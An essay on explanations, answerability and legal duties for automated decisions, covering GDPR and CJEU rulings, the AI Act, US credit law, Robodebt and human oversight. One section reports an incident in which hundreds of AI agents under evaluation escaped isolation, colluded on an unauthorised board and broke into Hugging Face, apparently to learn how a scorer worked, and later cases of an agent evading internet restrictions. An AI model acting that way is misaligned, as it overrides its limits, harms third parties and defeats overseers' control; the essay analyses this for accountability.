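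This is a strong argument when everyone agrees on the goal. Patient and doctor both want the correct diagnosis, so good evidence of accuracy may be all they need. But a loan applicant may object to a bank's use of her postcode even if postcodes predict repayment very well, and evidence of accuracy does not address her objection. Average accuracy would not have helped Taylor either, because a screening program could be right about 99% of applicants and still have given her somebody else's criminal record.

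Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people usually want to understand an algorithm to serve some other goal, such as preventing discrimination, and that they can often achieve that goal more directly. A regulator with thousands of records can check whether a program discriminates by comparing its results for different groups, without knowing how it works inside, but a single applicant has only her own record and can't make that comparison. Still, Krishnan and Vredenburgh disagree less than they seem to, because a bank can often tell an applicant which information it used, what its policy is and the reasons for that policy, even if nobody understands every calculation in the program.

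Another objection is that critics expect more of machines than of people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that a judge gives reasons for her decision, and nobody asks her to describe what went on in her brain. They argue that people should expect the same kind of explanation from a machine. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, reply that some situations call for a higher standard for algorithms. One reason might be that one program can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases.

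A judge's stated reasons may leave out what influenced her, as Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest. But once she has stated them, a higher court can reject them, and lawyers can hold her to them in the next case. A program's stated reasons, by contrast, commit nobody unless the bank using it has to stand by them. If a bank tells one applicant that an income of £30,000 would have been enough and then refuses the next one at £35,000, it should have to explain why.

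### Explanations that move the blame

Lima and colleagues argue that explanations can also misplace blame. A program that gives reasons for its decisions may look like someone who can be blamed for them, which draws attention away from its developers. They cite research in which people blamed an AI that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed a human judge. They infer that explanations would increase this blame, but the research they cite does not show that, and they did not run an experiment to test it.

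Lima and colleagues also think that explanations can shift blame to the people a program makes decisions about. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with £5,000 more income, it may sound as though she controlled the result, even though she may have no way to earn more and had no say in the rule. They warn that developers could deliberately use such explanations to escape responsibility, and call for regulation to prevent it.

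A human operator supervising an automated system may be blamed for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. The board named the inattention of the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing one. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years'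 probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame because she had been looking down instead of at the road. But Uber had given her a job in which most people's attention would fail sooner or later, and Sterz and colleagues would not count someone who cannot stay attentive as an effective supervisor. The investigators had good records of both the operator and the car, but the records alone did not determine which party would be prosecuted.

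*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a public employee who uses a program to rank job applicants. She has had poor training and little time, management strongly encourages her to use the program, and she does not know that it is unsuitable for these applicants. When a rejected candidate asks for reasons, she honestly replies that the program seemed the fairest method available. Her answer is unsatisfactory, but neither her manager nor the program's maker owes the candidate another. Loi and Spielkamp call answerability merely formal when the public can question an administrator but not the developer whose goals shaped the program.

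### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably done it. The attack had taken place from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face had therefore told the public about the break-in before OpenAI knew it had anything to explain.

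The information stage took until 26 August, when OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports. METR, which evaluates AI models, covered the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

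These findings are useful for correction even if METR is wrong about the agents' motive, because the messages show that the isolation failed and OpenAI can repair it either way. For accountability, the important questions are why OpenAI relied on that isolation and why it took a week after the attack to identify its own agents. OpenAI has to justify both itself, because no record of the agents' reasoning could do so.

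In September, OpenAI also began to face questions from a forum it had not chosen. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry. At the end of the month, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so it was not a response to the disclosure.

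OpenAI had meanwhile imposed some consequences on itself. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Axios also reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. These steps may well have been right, and they probably cost the company a lot. But OpenAI chose them and decided when they would end, so it was acting as its own forum.

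The changes did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, as the Press Trust of India reported, an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. By the end of September, it had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

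On 29 September, OpenAI and five other companies signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could improve the information outsiders receive and ask questions a company would rather avoid. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. On 5 October, the New York City Council questioned witnesses from AI companies about the risks of their systems.

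Shambaugh could not find out who ran the agent that attacked him, but Hugging Face knew within days whose agents had broken in. Baum and colleagues do not extend their theory to a case with hundreds of cooperating agents and a company in charge, but Kiener's reason for strict answerability seems to apply here. OpenAI had an opportunity to take precautions when it decided how to isolate the agents, so it owes Hugging Face an answer even if no one could have foreseen this particular attack.

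## Legal duties to explain automated decisions

An institution that owes people an explanation may never give one unless a court or regulator can insist, so lawmakers have turned some moral claims to an explanation into legal duties. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) was an early statement of when the law should demand an explanation from an automated system. It examined when American law and custom demand one from people, and found three usual conditions. The decision must have affected somebody other than the person who made it. Somebody must be able to act on the knowledge that it was wrong, for example by paying compensation. A casino can't demand that a winning gambler explain his bet, because it could do nothing with the answer. There must also be some reason to suspect an error, such as a strange result or the use of an input that should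 not matter.

One proposal is that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. A tester can often answer these by varying the inputs, without revealing how the program works internally. But the operator must have stored the data from each decision, so the program has to be designed to store it.

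The condition about suspecting an error is hard for an individual to meet. The Red Cross turned down Catherine Taylor because of another woman's criminal charge, and she could hardly have suspected a mix-up before she read the reason. The main European and American duties do not require the person to suspect an error.

| Duty | Who owes the account, and to whom | What it must contain | What the recipient can have corrected |
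|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, to the person it affects | How the program used her data, and the likely consequences | Wrong data. She can usually also have a person look at the decision, and contest it |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | The system's developer, to the people who oversee it | What they need to understand its limits and interpret its output | They can overrule an output or stop the system |
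| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The organisation using the system, to the person affected | The system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements | Nothing under the article itself |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | The lender, to the applicant | The specific principal reasons for the refusal | Nothing directly, but she can sue over discrimination |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | The lender, to an applicant refused because of a credit report | Which agency supplied the report, and any score used | Errors in the report, by disputing them with the agency |

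### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". None of these rights guarantees a different outcome, since the employee who intervenes may confirm the original decision.

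The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole. If a program only supplies a score and somebody else makes the decision, there may be no automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, considered this argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The CJEU (2023) held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

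If SCHUFA's scoring had not counted as a decision, the CJEU pointed out, OQ could not have obtained the information from either SCHUFA or the lender. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would not have been the one making a decision, and the lender, which was, generally would not know how the score was calculated. The ruling puts the duty on the party that has the information. It also makes such scoring unlawful unless an exception applies, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether one does.

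The ruling doesn't specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score. It presumably covers a bank that follows the score in 99% of cases, but may not cover one that follows it in 60%. Other courts have also looked at what the people involved actually do. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had cut off several drivers by automated decision, because its employees' role was little more than symbolic.

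### What the explanation must contain

The next major case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her. But according to the Austrian court, the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

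The CJEU ruled that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had "actually applied", clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit score, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The CJEU based this on the right to contest a decision, which people cannot fully use without understanding the reasons for it.

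The words "actually applied" legally require a faithful explanation, so an agency that sends a plausible but false one has not complied. But CK can't easily tell whether an explanation is faithful. The Austrian court's expert thought that to check, she would need the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not make that list compulsory. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law that generally denied applicants access when it would reveal trade secrets was incompatible with the GDPR.

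This arrangement is sensible because a court can check things that an applicant can't, but it is slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had not explained itself properly. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, considered the duty fulfilled, although the agency had sent nothing more. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian court did. Its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that such a ruling does not settle the dispute, which went back to the court in Vienna. Even a full explanation would only have allowed CK to begin contesting the refusal.

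### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include programs that assess people's credit, rank job applicants or decide who gets welfare benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it is behaving abnormally, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions cover most of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access, but they do not expressly require anyone to measure whether the overseers catch errors.

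Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, including those a person made with the system's help. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for businesses, stresses that the organisation using the system owes the explanation, while the developer only has to supply the information needed to construct one. If the developer's instructions lack detail, a bank that has bought a scoring program could be in the same position as the lender in the SCHUFA case. The article covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. To have the decision changed, she has to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination.

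Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product safety law, such as medical devices.

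The amended text reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones only three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and it is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86's right to an explanation before those rules take effect.

Many existing systems may never have to comply. Under the Omnibus, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could put a scoring program into service in November 2027 and stay outside the high-risk rules as long as it made no significant changes to the design. If the bank later found a fault that required a redesign, fixing it would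 bring the program under the Act, so the bank would have a reason to delay the repair.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) concludes that the Omnibus left the Act's core obligations unchanged. However, the Omnibus did weaken one obligation that matters for oversight, as organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough and need only take measures to help them develop that understanding. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

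### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to give its actual reasons, even if an applicant would not see how they relate to repaying a loan. For example, the lender must list the age of her car if that lowered her score enough to be a principal reason for the refusal.

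The notice can still be uninformative. According to the same commentary, a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that she had moved too recently. She learns which factor mattered but not how long she would have to wait for a different decision. She would learn more from the explanation the CJEU suggested for CK.

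The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives the applicant a better way to get errors corrected. If the refusal was based on a credit report, the lender must identify the agency that supplied it. She can then get a free copy and dispute anything inaccurate. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate and to correct or delete what it can't verify, but the lender does not have to reconsider the loan.

Both statutes remain in force. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, said that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, and in November it proposed narrowing the discrimination rules in Regulation B. Neither step removed the duty to give reasons, because Congress wrote it into the statute.

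### Houston: scores that nobody could check

The Houston school district rated its teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved, and teachers with low ratings could lose their jobs. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings with secret software. The teachers' union and several teachers sued, and a federal court ruled on the main questions in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017).

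The judge rejected the teachers' claim that using the scores was irrational, because the constitution allows a public employer to use an imprecise method. But he let them go to trial on another claim, that the scoring system put them at risk of losing their jobs without a fair procedure. He did not find that the scores were wrong, but the district conceded that nobody outside SAS could verify them. A mistyped figure or a fault in the code could make a teacher look ineffective, and she would have no way to show the error.

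A plain-language reason, such as "Your students improved less than expected", would not have helped her, because the mistake might have been in how the expected improvement was calculated. She needed the data and the formula, which the CJEU considers a poor explanation for someone like CK. The explanation a person needs to understand a decision can be quite different from what an expert needs to check it.

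The district had also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a score even after someone found a mistake. The judge wrote of the system's "house-of-cards fragility". Each score depended on the others, so correcting one meant paying SAS to rerun the whole district's figures, which could change everybody's results.

He did not order SAS to reveal its software. He reasoned that if a public body makes important decisions by a secret method that people can't challenge, the remedy is to stop using the method, and the company can keep its secrets. In a settlement that October, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the scores could not be verified.

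### Robodebt: a method that anyone could check

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme was technically simple. It was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their earnings. The program divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what they had reported for each fortnight. If they did not supply other evidence, the program could treat the average as what they had earned in each fortnight.

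Suppose a woman received benefits for 13 fortnights while she had no work, and correctly reported no income. She then found a job, stopped claiming, and earned A$26,000 in the other 13 fortnights of the year. The program averages her earnings over the whole year, counts A$1,000 as unreported income for each fortnight she was on benefits, and calculates a debt. Her entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight, which the yearly total does not show. Staff had previously used their powers to get payslips and other records from employers. Under the scheme, people had to find such evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years before.

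The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that using averages in this way would not be lawful without new legislation. The government began the scheme anyway in 2015. The commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose 2017 report on the scheme did not settle whether averaging was lawful.

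From 2017, some people who challenged their debts won at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so officials could cancel individual debts without changing the method they used on everyone else. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left little for the court to decide.

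A second claimant, Deanna Amato, obtained a court declaration in November 2019 that her debt was invalid, and the government stopped relying on averages alone at about the same time. In 2021, the Federal Court said the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people under the scheme. The government had by then agreed to refund the money it had collected and to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A public service inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct.

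A right to an explanation might have helped many people, because a letter that plainly set out the calculation would have shown them what to dispute. But officials with the power to stop the scheme already had an adequate account of it, and for almost five years no forum could force the government to act on it. The commission recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear way to have them reviewed, and open their rules to independent experts. It also proposed a body with the power to audit such systems.

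### Whether people who get reasons contest decisions

There is very little evidence on whether explanations lead people to contest automated decisions and win. The most direct study would give explanations to some people a program had refused but not to others, then count the successful challenges in each group. No such study seems to have been published. Research on related procedures does show how often people complain and what happens when they do.

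In a US Federal Trade Commission study reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with a researcher's help. About a quarter found and disputed an error that might affect their credit score, and roughly four in five of those got at least one change to their reports. This suggests that disputes over data can work. People without such help would probably find fewer errors, and the study did not track whether anyone then got a loan.

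Few people in the United States appeal when a private Medicare plan refuses to approve a treatment, even though the insurer must give reasons. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in 2025 that these insurers had refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Perhaps only people with strong cases appealed, but if even a quarter of the unchallenged refusals would have been overturned on appeal, about 700,000 mistaken refusals stood. Not all of the refusals were automated, and it is unclear from these figures whether better explanations would have led to more appeals.

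### Testing oversight before relying on it

Many laws rely on a human reviewer to catch errors before anyone has to complain. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and made two criticisms. First, the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect of them, which fits the experiments on overreliance. Second, the policies make matters worse by giving governments an excuse to use faulty algorithms. An agency can answer objections by pointing to the reviewer, and can also blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

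Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the reviewers.

One reply is that reviewers do more than catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list other roles, such as slowing a process down, treating people with dignity and giving them someone who can answer for the decision. They too criticise laws that add a human without specifying the human's role. A reviewer who rarely catches errors might still be worth having if applicants can talk to her, provided nobody presents her as protection against errors. Robodebt also shows that removing people can do harm, because it cut back the checks with employers that might have exposed many of the false debts.

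In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Laux (2023) accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad motives, and proposes treating them as democracies treat officials. Overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and make some decisions jointly, and others could review their work. These measures might improve oversight, but an agency would still have to check whether they had.

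An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, published while the AI Act was still a proposal, argued that the Act was wrong to assume that human oversight would work. It described an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard a program's bad advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the program worked. It recommended that the assessment high-risk systems must pass before use include randomised trials of oversight. It also argued that a system should not be used in its existing form if it showed biases that its overseers could not prevent.

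Overseers may perform better in a trial before launch than they will later, because they are fresh and know that someone is watching. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. He therefore wants agencies to test whether reviewers can still detect failures after repeated use, and to keep monitoring them after launch.

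A bank could run such a trial with old applications for which it knows the right answer, randomly assigning each one either to the program alone or to the program and a reviewer. Suppose the program wrongly refuses 60 of every 1,000 applicants and makes no other mistakes. The reviewers correct 24 of those refusals but also approve 40 people who can't repay. The number of errors rises from 60 to 76, so by that count the oversight fails. But a regulator who thinks a wrongful refusal is at least twice as bad as an unpaid loan would pass it. The law would therefore have to specify how to weigh the two kinds of error, preferably before anyone sees the results.
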